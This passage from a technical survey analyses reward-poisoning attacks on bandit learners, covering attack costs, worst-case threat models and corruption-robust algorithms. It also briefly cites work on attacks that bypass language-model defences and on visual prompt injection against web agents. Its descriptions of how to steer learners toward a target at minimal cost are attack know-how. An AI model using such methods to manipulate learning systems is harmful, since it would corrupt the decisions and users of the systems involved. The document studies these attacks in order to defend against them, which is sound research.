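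| Noise (σ) | Gap | Jun and colleagues, on UCB | Zuo, on UCB | Zuo, on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

Under Zuo's attacks, the learner never pulled the non-target arm more than twice. The gap hardly affects the attack cost, since the attacker has to offset it only once or twice instead of more than a hundred times. Noise affects the attack on UCB more than the one on Thompson sampling, because UCB's bonus is proportional to σ, while the spread of the Thompson sampler's draws in this study doesn't depend on σ.

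An oracle attack with a margin equal to σ would lead to about 124 pulls, so its cost would be about 124 × (gap + σ), which is 25, 261, 261 and 497 for the four rows. If the simulated attack in the column for Jun and colleagues used Δ₀ = σ, the usual choice when T is unknown, then its cost was lower than that of the oracle attack with the same margin in every row, by at most about 10%.

### The least an attacker must spend

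Zuo's lower bound for UCB concerns two arms with normally distributed rewards and a long enough horizon. If the attacker spends less than

Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1,

then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm in more than T/26 rounds, and the attack fails. The reasoning is the same as for the choice of margin: the attacker has to push the better arm's index below the target's, and even the cheapest way of doing so means cancelling a bonus of order σ√(log T). The bound applies whatever the attacker knows, including the means and the horizon. An omniscient attacker therefore can't do better than √(log T) growth, which Zuo's much less informed attacker already achieves up to factors of order log(log T).

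The bound is more useful for showing how the total change to rewards grows than for estimating its size. For σ = 2, a gap of 2 and a million rounds, the bound is about 2.6, while Zuo's attack changed rewards by a total of 31. For articles X and Z alone, the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out. As of October 2026, *Beyond Reward Suppression* still credits Zuo with the near-optimal attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling when the attacker can change rewards by any amount.

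Epsilon-greedy is different because it keeps exploring whatever the margin. If it explores each arm with probability c/t in round t, it pulls the better arm about c × log T times, however bad that arm's record looks. Each of these pulls brings in a genuine reward that is Δ higher than the target's on average, and the attacker has to cancel the difference. Zuo proves that if the attacker changes the rewards by no more than c × Δ × log T / 6 in total, then with probability 0.8 the attack fails, meaning that the learner pulls the better arm in more than a quarter of the rounds. The total change must therefore grow at least logarithmically with T, and both the oracle attack with a small margin and Jun and colleagues' attack achieve this rate. By this measure, epsilon-greedy is harder to attack than UCB, although it is the cruder learner.

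### How little ignorance of the means protects

Under the standard protocol, keeping the means secret hardly protects a learner. In the example, the lowest attack cost is 2.7 if the attacker knows the means and 3.3 if it doesn't. Not knowing the algorithm or the horizon can matter more, because it affects the attacker's choice of margin.

Much of this depends on the attacker being free to enter any value. If genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so a constant attack with A = 1.1 succeeds without any estimates. Against UCB in the example, it changes rewards by a total of five or six units, far less than the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1. But it gives X a recorded mean of −0.2, and the share of an article that someone reads can't be negative. One conference reviewer of Jun and colleagues' paper liked its move from the oracle attack to a more realistic one, but asked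 why an attacker should be able to manipulate rewards arbitrarily. A site that accepted only valid values would block the constant attack with A = 1.1, as well as the attacks on UCB that change rewards the least.

What the attacker can change also decides the outcome in a related attack. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who can't alter rewards but can swap the arm. The learner chooses X, the attacker secretly shows the visitor another article, and the learner credits X with the result. The attack cost is the number of rounds with a swap. An attacker who knows the means replaces every non-target arm with the worst one, so that they all look worse than the target. Liu and Lai call this trivial. Their own attacker doesn't know the means, so it uses the genuine rewards so far to judge which arm's mean could plausibly be lowest,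 and swaps in that arm. Against UCB, it also succeeds with a number of swaps of order log T, although the bound has an additional factor that grows with the number of arms.

Both attackers need the target to be better than some other arm. Y would be a feasible target, since the attacker could pass off Z's rewards as X's. Z would not be, because it is the worst of the three and no swap can make X or Y look worse. Liu and Lai prove that even an attacker who knows every mean exactly cannot use this kind of attack to make UCB pull the worst arm in all but a logarithmic number of rounds at logarithmic cost.

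## Arguments for and against assuming the worst

Theorists study the omniscient attacker mainly because a guarantee against it also covers weaker attackers. A site with such a guarantee doesn't have to find out how much a particular seller of fake clicks knows.

1. Every attacker the site worries about can do only what the omniscient attacker can also do.
2. A certain limit on harm holds for everything the omniscient attacker can do.
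3. The limit therefore holds for every attacker the site worries about.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first requires that the attacker in the model be able to do everything a real attacker can. The second requires a proof, since no experiment can try everything an omniscient attacker could do.

### Guarantees carry down and attacks carry up

Take a fixed learner, and let S be the set of strategies open to a weak attacker and S⁺ the set open to a strong one. If S⁺ contains everything in S, then

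greatest regret from any strategy in S ≤ greatest regret from any strategy in S⁺,

because adding options to a set can't lower its maximum.

Suppose a theorem limits a site's loss to 5,000 clicks in a million rounds against any omniscient attacker who changes rewards by at most 100 in total. A rival publisher knows neither the click rates nor the algorithm, but can erase 100 clicks. The site still loses at most 5,000 clicks, because the omniscient attacker could have erased the same 100. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write that "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one", and they use this to check experiments. If a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker, the experimenters have missed an attack.

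Results about successful attacks apply in the opposite direction, from weaker attackers to stronger ones, because an attack works for anyone who has the powers it uses. In the example with articles X, Y and Z, the smallest successful attack on UCB changes rewards by only 2.7 units, but the attacker has to record that one visitor read about minus 60% of article X. The site therefore can't infer from this attack what people could do if they can only open the page and read or not read. Zuo's attack on UCB uses neither the true means nor the horizon, so many attackers who are far from omniscient could use it, provided they can see each pull and enter any reward value.

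### When a real attacker has a move the model lacks

The inclusion condition fails if the real attacker can make even one move that the model leaves out, however weak that attacker is otherwise. One example is the fake user who reviews a restaurant that the app didn't recommend. A bound proved for the standard protocol might still hold against this user, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

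Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated such a failure with image classifiers. In the research they criticise, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. One defence for recognising handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it under these rules. Gilmer and colleagues instead altered the background as much as they liked while keeping the digit legible, and the defence failed on every image. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, and typically found an error within six attempts. This attack requires no knowledge of the model, but it succeeded where fully informed attacks had failed, because it could make larger changes.

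Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that withstanding small changes to an image doesn't imply withstanding realistic attacks, but that failing against small changes almost certainly implies failing against realistic attacks. This is plausible for images, since someone who can replace a whole picture can also change a few pixels. The second implication doesn't hold for bandits, because the standard attacker can rewrite other users' clicks and most real attackers can't. A learner that fails against the standard attacker may therefore be safe from most real ones.

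Inclusion also depends on the size of the attack. A bound for attackers who change rewards by at most 100 in total doesn't cover one who can change them by 200, and it is unclear what the bound implies for an attacker who pays for each fake account. A defender can restore inclusion by adding the missing move to the model and proving a new bound, or by making the move impossible in the real system. The restaurant app, for example, could accept reviews only from users to whom it had recommended the restaurant.

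### Proven limits and demonstrated attacks

Let H\* be the greatest harm that any attacker in some class can do to a learner. A proof that covers the whole class gives an upper bound on H\*. An attack that causes harm h shows only that H\* is at least h, because a better attack may exist.

Biggio and Roli blur this distinction. They write that testing a system against an attacker with perfect knowledge provides "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation" it may suffer. Such a test measures h, which is an upper bound only if the attack is the best possible one. In that case, nobody with less knowledge and no additional reach could do more harm. Biggio and Roli define the attack as the solution to an optimisation problem, so in principle it is the best one, but researchers can seldom solve the problem exactly. Carlini and colleagues call it usually intractable, and Gilmer and colleagues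 note that it is NP-hard in general for small changes to images. Approximate attacks give what Gilmer and colleagues call "potentially loose bounds (in the wrong direction)". Carlini and colleagues correctly say that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, which is a lower bound on harm.

A demonstrated attack can greatly overstate the minimum change to rewards that an attacker needs. Against UCB, Zuo's attack needed only a small fraction of the total change that Jun and colleagues' attack needed. Zuo's lower bound avoids this error because it is a proof and covers attacks that nobody has designed yet.

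Some recent work still confuses the worst case with the worst result among the attacks tested. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) protects a model against attackers who query it repeatedly and watch its scores. The paper's tests let the attacker occasionally accept a worse result to escape dead ends. The paper calls the outcome the defence's "worst-case performance", but it is the worst case only among the tactics tried. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which defends systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, is more careful. It adapts its attack to the defence and states that the results "do not establish the worst case".

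*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that no attacker can authorise an action, and separately measures how often attacks get past the rest of the defence. The most elaborate coordinated attacks succeeded in none of 30 scenarios, but an attack with a true success rate of 9.5% would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in twenty. The paper also says that an outsider with less information could do no better than the attackers tested, but that would follow only if the tested attacks were the best available.

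elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, make the transfer argument without a proof for the second premise. They study intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic as malicious or benign. They tested about 2,200 configurations against three attacks that use the model's gradients, meaning information about which small changes to an input would most increase the model's error. The best design, a shallow network with about 30 input features, kept the success rate of these attacks below 30% even when the changes were large. The authors concede that real attackers hardly ever have access to gradients. They argue that a design which survives such harsh conditions must be even more valuable in realistic ones.

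That conclusion doesn't follow, because the design survived only three of the attacks open to a fully informed attacker. The authors partly attribute its success to gradient masking, in which many gradients are exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Carlini and colleagues warn that masking can stop such attacks without reducing the number of inputs that fool the model. elShehaby and Matrawy say that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without gradients, and masking does not prevent those. A less informed attacker could therefore do more harm than the three attacks did.

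### Why assume that the attacker knows the system

The case for granting the attacker so much knowledge comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later condensed the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and say that nobody can reasonably expect to keep a defence's algorithm secret.

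Secrets leak, and sometimes their owners publish them. Gmail used a classifier called Magika to decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment, and Google had released Magika to the public with the same parameters. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, could therefore attack it with full knowledge, and fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. An attacker can estimate other secrets, such as the mean rewards in a bandit problem.

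Another argument is that defences designed against known attacks tend to fail against new ones. Carlini and colleagues note that a model trained to resist one attack can become specialised to it, so that testing with the same attack overstates its robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reached a similar result for language models, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says the latter's attacks bypassed twelve published defences with success rates above 90%. A news site that had learned to reject sudden drops in an article's clicks would be similarly vulnerable to an attacker who lowered them gradually. A proven bound holds against both attackers, as long as the threat model includes both.

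Worst-case analysis can also reveal failures that involve no attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. A bound on the harm from altered rewards holds whether a rival or a logging error altered them.

### What Kerckhoffs's principle does not cover

Kerckhoffs did not assume that the enemy has the key. According to Carlini and colleagues, a defender may rely on a secret that is easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker can't extract by querying the system. The table applies these two conditions to a bandit learner.

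| Information | Can the site replace it? | Can an outsider work it out? | Assume the attacker has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and settings | Only by changing the learner | Often | Yes |
| True click rates | No | Yes, by estimation | Yes |
| Past showings and clicks | No | In part | Yes, to be safe |
| Future random draws | Yes, every round | No, if the generator is sound | No |
| Key for signing click records | Yes | No | No |

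Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep fresh random numbers secret, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. This supports the corruption model's rule that the attacker knows the probability of each pull but not the learner's random numbers. They don't accept as a secret a random value that the defender chooses once and reuses, because an attacker can recover it by comparing expected and observed outputs. A site that explored its articles in the same "random" order every day would have this problem.

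Kerckhoffs's principle justifies assuming most of the omniscient attacker's knowledge, but not its control over the data. Someone who knows everything in the table but can't add or change a record does no harm. Control over the data needs a separate justification for each system, because whether an outsider can edit the click log depends on the site's access controls, and whether one can create fake visitors depends on how easily the site accepts new ones.

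### Whether the attacker has to be realistic

Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons must give at least one convincing real case. They found well over fifty papers on defences against small changes to images, but no convincing case in which an attacker had to keep the changes imperceptible. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, crop or re-film the picture to evade automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that knocking over a stop sign would be easier than altering it so that a self-driving car misreads it, which is a common example in the literature.

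A real omniscient attacker on a bandit learner would most likely be an insider, or an intruder who can write to the reward log. Such a person may have easier options than manipulating the learner. At *The New York Times*, for example, somebody with enough access could pin article B to the top of the home page.

This objection is stronger against attacks than against bounds. An attack presented as a threat must be one that someone can carry out. A bound applies to real attackers as long as the model covers everything they can do, even if none of them can do everything the model allows. But nobody can check this unless the defender says who those attackers are. In that sense, even a theorist needs Gilmer and colleagues' realistic cases.

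Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagrees. He considers work on small changes useful basic research that may matter for security later. According to the paper, he and others originally proposed such changes as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would generalise, but the best solutions so far seem not to have done so.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of attacks that used gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, they found evasion tricks that have been in use for decades.

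They also question how researchers measure an attacker's effort and expenses. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Bandit research has a similar problem, because the total change to rewards doesn't measure what a seller would spend on accounts and labour, or the risk of a ban.

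There are two replies. First, a lack of known cases is weak evidence, since a successful attack may leave no trace. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and say that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Second, a worst-case bound covers crude attackers too, provided that they satisfy the inclusion condition, so the finding doesn't refute any bound. It does affect priorities. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. A site with limited money could accept both views by stopping the common attackers first and not claiming to have stopped the others.

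### How often systems give attackers the access that research assumes

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most-studied kinds of attack. Each kind was possible in some systems, but research on these attacks was often "too generous" to the attacker.

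Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases and open access in 6.6%. Outsiders could submit inputs to the model in 34.6% of cases, but could both submit inputs and inspect the model in only 4.1%. Most papers on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data, assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues measured what an attacker could alter by the share of data a company drew from public sources, and few of the companies had a share in that range.

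A weakness in 4.1% of systems could still matter a great deal, because attackers choose their targets. A closed database also protects less than it appears to. At least 42% of the respondents whose training data was inaccessible took some of it from public sources, where someone could tamper with it before the company collected it.

The survey supports the criticism that the standard attacker of bandit learners is assumed to have more access than is realistic. On a news site, for example, this attacker rewrites other visitors' clicks, which requires the kind of access that most companies deny to outsiders. But the survey doesn't justify general complacency about attacks. The site's learner trains on visitors' clicks, so anyone who can visit the site can contribute training data, even if the database is closed.

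### Whether ordinary security is enough

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should rely on ordinary security instead of models built to withstand attack. Robust models are usually less accurate, and this loss affects every prediction, whether or not anyone attacks. If all errors are equally costly, a robust model is worthwhile only when

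loss of accuracy < normal accuracy × share of predictions under attack.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions are attacked, making it robust is worthwhile only if that lowers its normal accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation favors the robust model by assuming that the ordinary model fails against every attack and that the robust one does no worse under attack than it does normally. Raff and colleagues note that an attack can do far more damage than an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, the acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points. The limit therefore depends heavily on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, which a company may not know. Bandit learners face a similar trade-off, since guarding against attacks that never come reduces their reward.

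Raff and colleagues recommend, among other ordinary measures, attaching a cryptographic signature to every training record when it is created, so that any later change is detectable. On a news site, this would stop an intruder who alters clicks on their way to the learner, as the standard attacker does. It wouldn't stop fake visitors, because the site would sign their clicks too. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that signatures don't prevent an attacker from corrupting data at the source.

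They rate poisoning as unrealistic for a typical company, but this judgement is less convincing for bandits. They chose case studies that exclude attacks people carried out without machine learning, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. The excluded attacks are the most relevant to bandit learners, which also learn continuously from the public.

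Raff and colleagues also say that ordinary measures aren't enough in some circumstances, such as when a data breach has given the attacker full knowledge of the model, or when attackers can buy a product like antivirus software and take it apart. Kerckhoffs's assumption holds in both cases.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The two sides still disagree, but their positions have moved closer on some points. Few researchers now defend testing only against a fixed list of old attacks, and many specify what the attacker knows separately from what it can do. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that an "attack claim is meaningful only under an explicit threat model".

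*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web against an attacker who tries to mislead the agents with malicious pop-ups. Following Kerckhoffs, it assumes that the attacker knows how each defence works, including its prompts and decision rules. But it keeps the attacker's access within plausible limits, allowing no view of the model's internal parameters and at most ten rounds of queries to refine an attack.

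Nasr and colleagues took a similar approach to repairing Gmail's classifier. They allowed the defender a few secrets and aimed to make attacks harder, without claiming to prevent them all. Even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against the new version, which Google deployed. Nasr and colleagues say the classifier only has to be robust enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system.

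Researchers still disagree about what defenders should do with limited resources. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends defences that rely on things an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as the source of the data. Raff and colleagues would often leave the model as it is and strengthen the system around it.

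## Limits on the harm an attacker with a fixed budget can do

An attacker who can change rewards by at most C in total, the attack budget, can shift the recorded average of an arm with N pulls by at most C/N. If C is 1,000 on the news site, the attacker can shift an article's average by up to 10 clicks per showing after 100 showings, far more than any true click rate, but by only 0.01 after 100,000. This holds whether the attacker alters 1,000 visitors' clicks by one each or enters minus 1,000 clicks for a single visitor. A learner that knows C can wait to reject an arm until the possible shift is too small to mislead it. The harm is then limited to what the learner loses while it waits.

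### Successive elimination with wide radius

Ordinary successive elimination pulls all arms equally often and drops an arm when its average is too far below the best one for chance to explain. Wang and colleagues analyse a version that also allows for an attack, successive elimination with wide radius (SE-WR). For rewards between 0 and 1, its confidence interval extends

w(N) = √(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N

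on either side of an arm's recorded average, where δ is the risk of failure that the learner accepts. The first term allows for chance and the second for the attack. SE-WR works as follows.

1. Start with all K arms as candidates.
2. Pull each candidate once and update its average.
3. Drop every candidate whose average is more than 2w(N) below the highest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the horizon.

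With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's genuine average stays within the first term of its true mean. The attacker can shift that average by at most the second term, so every recorded average is within w(N) of the true mean. The best arm's recorded average is therefore never more than 2w(N) below another arm's, so the learner never drops that arm.

An inferior arm with gap Δ does get dropped. Suppose that this arm and the best arm have each had

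N = 64 log(2KT/δ) / Δ² + 8C / Δ

pulls. Each term of w(N) is then less than Δ/8, so w(N) is less than Δ/4. The two recorded averages differ by at least Δ − 2w(N), which is more than Δ/2, while the threshold 2w(N) is less than Δ/2. The learner therefore drops the arm by this point at the latest. Each pull of the arm costs Δ, so its total contribution to regret is at most

64 log(2KT/δ) / Δ + 8C.

The gap cancels out of the second term because a larger gap reduces the number of pulls the learner needs to overcome the attack but increases the regret from each pull. Total regret is of order log T divided by the gap, summed over the inferior arms, plus KC for the attack.

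Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed the same wider intervals for medium attackers in 2018. Their theorem has a term of C/Δ for each arm, although they remark later in the paper that C alone is enough. Wang and colleagues prove this sharper bound and show that it also holds for strong attackers.

The proof uses only the size of the attacker's budget, not what the attacker knows, so the limit holds for an omniscient attacker and even for one who foresees every future reward.

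The news site has a million visitors and two articles with a gap of 0.20. With δ = K/T, the value that Wang and colleagues use, log(2KT/δ) is 28.3. If the site assumes a budget of 1,000, the formula allows about 85,000 showings of B and a loss of about 17,000 clicks, of which 9,000 are due to chance and 8,000 to the attack. The formula's constants are larger than necessary, and solving w(N) = Δ/4 directly lowers these limits to about 42,000 showings and 8,400 clicks. A successful attack on UCB would lose the site nearly 200,000 clicks, and an attacker who could enter any value would need a total change of only about 6.

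### Why no learner can avoid the factor K

An attacker with a budget of C can cause a loss of KC, even though it can't spend the same unit on two arms. This is because the learner doesn't know which arm the attacker is tampering with, so it has to pull every arm enough times to withstand the whole budget being spent on that arm.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, using an argument from earlier work on linear bandits. They consider K possible problems. In each, one arm always gives a small reward ε and the others always give 0, and the problems differ only in which arm gives ε. Whenever the learner pulls that arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0. The attacker can do this C/ε times, and until then the learner receives only zeros in every problem.

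Suppose K is 10, ε is 0.1 and C is 1,000. The attacker can then hide the good arm for 10,000 pulls. After 50,000 rounds, at least five of the ten arms have had no more than 10,000 pulls each. If the good arm is one of these, the learner has pulled worthless arms at least 40,000 times and lost 0.1 each time, or at least 4,000 in total. In general, the loss is at least about C × (K/2 − 1), which is of order KC. Randomising doesn't help the learner much, because if the good arm is equally likely to be any of the ten, it is among the less-pulled arms at least half the time.

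The attacker in this proof has to see each reward and be able to erase it, but it doesn't need to know the mean rewards, the algorithm or the horizon. A site therefore can't bring the worst-case loss below order KC by keeping these secret. To do that, it would have to restrict what the attacker can change.

Even without an attack, every learner has regret of order √(KT) on some problem, so no learner can guarantee less than order √(KT) + KC across all gaps. Wang and colleagues match this bound, up to a logarithmic factor, with a variant of SE-WR that stops eliminating arms once the remaining ones are so close that telling them apart would add more regret than it saves. With ten arms, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, √(KT) is about 3,200 and KC is 10,000. The total is about 13,000, or 1.3% of the million units at stake. This leaves out constants and logarithms, which can make the figure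 several times larger.

### When the learner does not know the budget

SE-WR needs a value for C, the attacker's budget. If the attacker uses more than that value, the learner may drop the best arm for good, and its regret can then grow linearly. Site operators seldom know an attacker's budget, so Wang and colleagues also designed learners that don't need a value for C.

The simplest solution is to run SE-WR with an assumed budget C of √(T/K), which is about 316 for ten arms and a million rounds. The allowance for the attack, KC, then equals √(KT), which is no larger than the regret the learner might have without an attack. Regret is therefore of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, for any attack within the assumed budget, but there is no guarantee for a larger attack.

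A second learner, phase elimination with wide radius (PE-WR), replaces the single assumed budget with a series of decreasing ones. It divides the horizon into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and calculates new averages in each. In the example, it assumes a budget of 316 for the first ten phases, which cover about 10,000 rounds. It then assumes 256, 128 and so on, down to 4 in the last phase, which starts after about 655,000 rounds.

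If the true budget is 100, the learner is protected until it enters the phase in which it assumes a budget of 64, after about 41,000 rounds. From then on, the attacker may make the learner drop the best arm, but the damage is still limited.

- The learner drops the best arm only if another arm looks clearly better. The attack can create that impression only if the other arm is nearly as good. If the mistake happens in a phase of L rounds, the best remaining arm is worse by an amount of order KC/L.
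- By the time of the mistake, the assumed budget has fallen to about C. It halves whenever the phase length doubles, and only about log₂ C halvings remain before it reaches 1. Later phases are therefore at most about C times as long as L.
- Multiplying a loss per round of KC/L by C × L rounds gives KC².

Regret is therefore at most of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. No learner with a guarantee of this form and regret of order √T without an attack can avoid the quadratic dependence on C, for reasons given in the next section.

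The third approach runs about twenty copies of an SE-WR variant, each assuming a different budget (2, 4, 8 and so on), and another bandit learner chooses among them based on their results. One version has expected regret of order √(KC) × T^(2/3), which grows more slowly with the budget but starts much higher. The table compares the bounds for ten arms and a million rounds, as shares of the million units at stake, leaving out constants and logarithms.

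| Budget | C known | C unknown, PE-WR | C unknown, choosing among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 10% | 32% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 90% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | No limit | No limit |

The learner's guarantee therefore depends heavily on knowing the budget. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 can cause a loss of about 1% if the learner knows the budget. If the learner doesn't know it, neither bound rules out a total loss, though such an attacker might not be able to cause one against these learners.

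### How much less a medium attacker can do

A medium attacker has to fix its alterations before the pull. If the learner randomises, this attacker can do much less harm than a strong attacker with the same budget, because alterations to arms that the learner doesn't pull also count against the budget. In the example where only one arm gives a reward, the medium attacker can't tell when the learner will pull that arm, so it has to erase the reward in every round. Its budget of 1,000 then lasts for 10,000 rounds instead of 10,000 pulls of that arm. The learner loses at most 0.1 per round in that time, or 1,000 in total, compared with at least 4,000 against a strong attacker.

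A loss of order C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give an example with two arms that pay 1 and 0. If an attacker makes the arms look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess and loses about C/2. The question for medium attackers has been how close a learner can get to this loss without knowing C.

Lykouris and colleagues' defence runs about log T copies of successive elimination and chooses among them at random, with copy number ℓ acting with probability 2^(−ℓ). If the attacker has a budget of 1,000, the tenth copy acts about once in 1,024 rounds and so receives about one unit of alteration on average, which is too little to mislead it. When it drops an arm, all the faster copies must drop that arm too. But it takes about a thousand times as long to drop an arm as a copy that acts in every round, and in the meantime the faster copies may keep pulling the wrong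 arm. The attack therefore adds a term of order KC/Δ to the regret for each inferior arm. With nine inferior arms, gaps of 0.2 and a budget of 1,000, these terms total 450,000 before logarithms.

Gupta and colleagues reduced this term to KC, or 10,000 in the example. Their learner, BARBAR, never drops an arm permanently. It works in epochs of increasing length, pulling arms in random order and each in proportion to the inverse square of its estimated gap. The estimates come only from the previous epoch, so the effect of an attack fades. Gupta and colleagues also sketched a learner that reduces the term to order C if it knows the budget, and left open whether one that doesn't know it could do the same.

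They also show why BARBAR itself can't. If the attacker erases the best arm's rewards throughout one epoch, all arms look equally good, so the learner pulls them equally often in the next epoch. That next epoch becomes K times as long as the attacked one, and the learner spends most of it on inferior arms.

Later learners close this gap. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of each epoch in advance, so the attacker can't stretch it, and give the spare pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. Their bound adds a term of order C, a term for each inferior arm of log² T divided by that arm's gap, and a term that doesn't depend on T. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* achieves order log T + C with a learner that needs only a few additions and multiplications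 per arm in each round.

Zimmert and Seldin had already obtained a comparable result in 2021 with a learner that solves an optimisation problem in every round. Hu and Chen later gave this bound as C plus, for each arm, log T divided by the gap, while Wang and colleagues quoted a form that grows only with the square root of C. Zimmert and Seldin count regret in altered rewards, and converting to true rewards can add an amount of order C, which helps explain the difference.

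The next table gives the part of each bound that comes from the attack, for ten arms and a budget of 1,000, without constants or logarithms.

| Attacker | Budget known | Budget unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000 |
| Strong | KC = 10,000 | KC² = 10,000,000 |

Not knowing the budget costs the learner almost nothing against a medium attacker, but it removes any useful guarantee against a strong one.

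### Why randomised defences fail when the attacker sees the pull

Lykouris and colleagues' slow copies are safe only because a medium attacker can't tell when one of them is about to act. A strong attacker often can, because once the fast copies have dropped the best arm, only slower copies still pull it. The attacker can save its budget for rounds when that arm is pulled, and the slow copies then receive nearly all of the budget instead of a thousandth.

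Di and Gu describe the same weakness in learners that divide each reward by the probability of the pull. A medium attacker gains nothing from this magnification on average. If the probability is 0.01, it must make about 100 alterations for one to count, and that one moves the estimate by 100, so each unit of budget moves the estimate by one. A strong attacker uses its budget only on the alteration that counts, so each unit moves the estimate by 100.

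Di and Gu's learner removes this advantage. It assigns each arm a radius, a number that limits how far an altered reward can move that arm's estimate. The limit is the same whichever arm the learner has just pulled, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting for a rare pull. Because the radii never shrink, the total distortion of an arm's estimate is at most 3C times the arm's final radius. When the learner chooses its probabilities, it gives each arm a bonus large enough to offset this distortion. Like the C/N term in SE-WR, the bonus keeps the learner trying arms that the attack may have made look bad.

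Di and Gu study linear bandits in which each arm has d features and the true rewards may change. When the attacker's budget C is known, regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithms, and no learner can improve on the dC term. If every arm has its own feature, d equals K and the term is again KC. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core of the algorithm and the proof strategy and worked out the derivations, which Di and Gu audited.

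The result answers a question raised by Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*. Their bound for a strong attacker was of order √(d³T) + dC. Di and Gu reduce it to d√T + dC for general sets of arms, although their method for very large sets is too slow to be practical. With ten features (d) and a million rounds (T), the first term, which doesn't depend on the attack, falls from about 32,000 to 10,000.

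Liu and colleagues prove that a medium attacker adds only √d × C to the learner's regret, which for ten features and a budget of 1,000 is about 3,200 instead of 10,000. They also prove that, for linear bandits with fixed true rewards, no deterministic learner can achieve this, because a medium attacker who can predict each pull is as dangerous as a strong one. Several earlier methods specified only how often to pull each arm in a phase. A learner that makes those pulls in a predictable order loses the better guarantee, whereas Liu and colleagues' learner picks an arm at random in every round.

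Randomised learners can still withstand strong attackers if their designers allow for the attack. Di and Gu cite a 2020 result by Yang and colleagues for arms without features. When an attacker with a known budget sees each pull, regret is of order √(KT log K) + KC log T. The attack term is again about KC, so randomising doesn't change the harm in that case.

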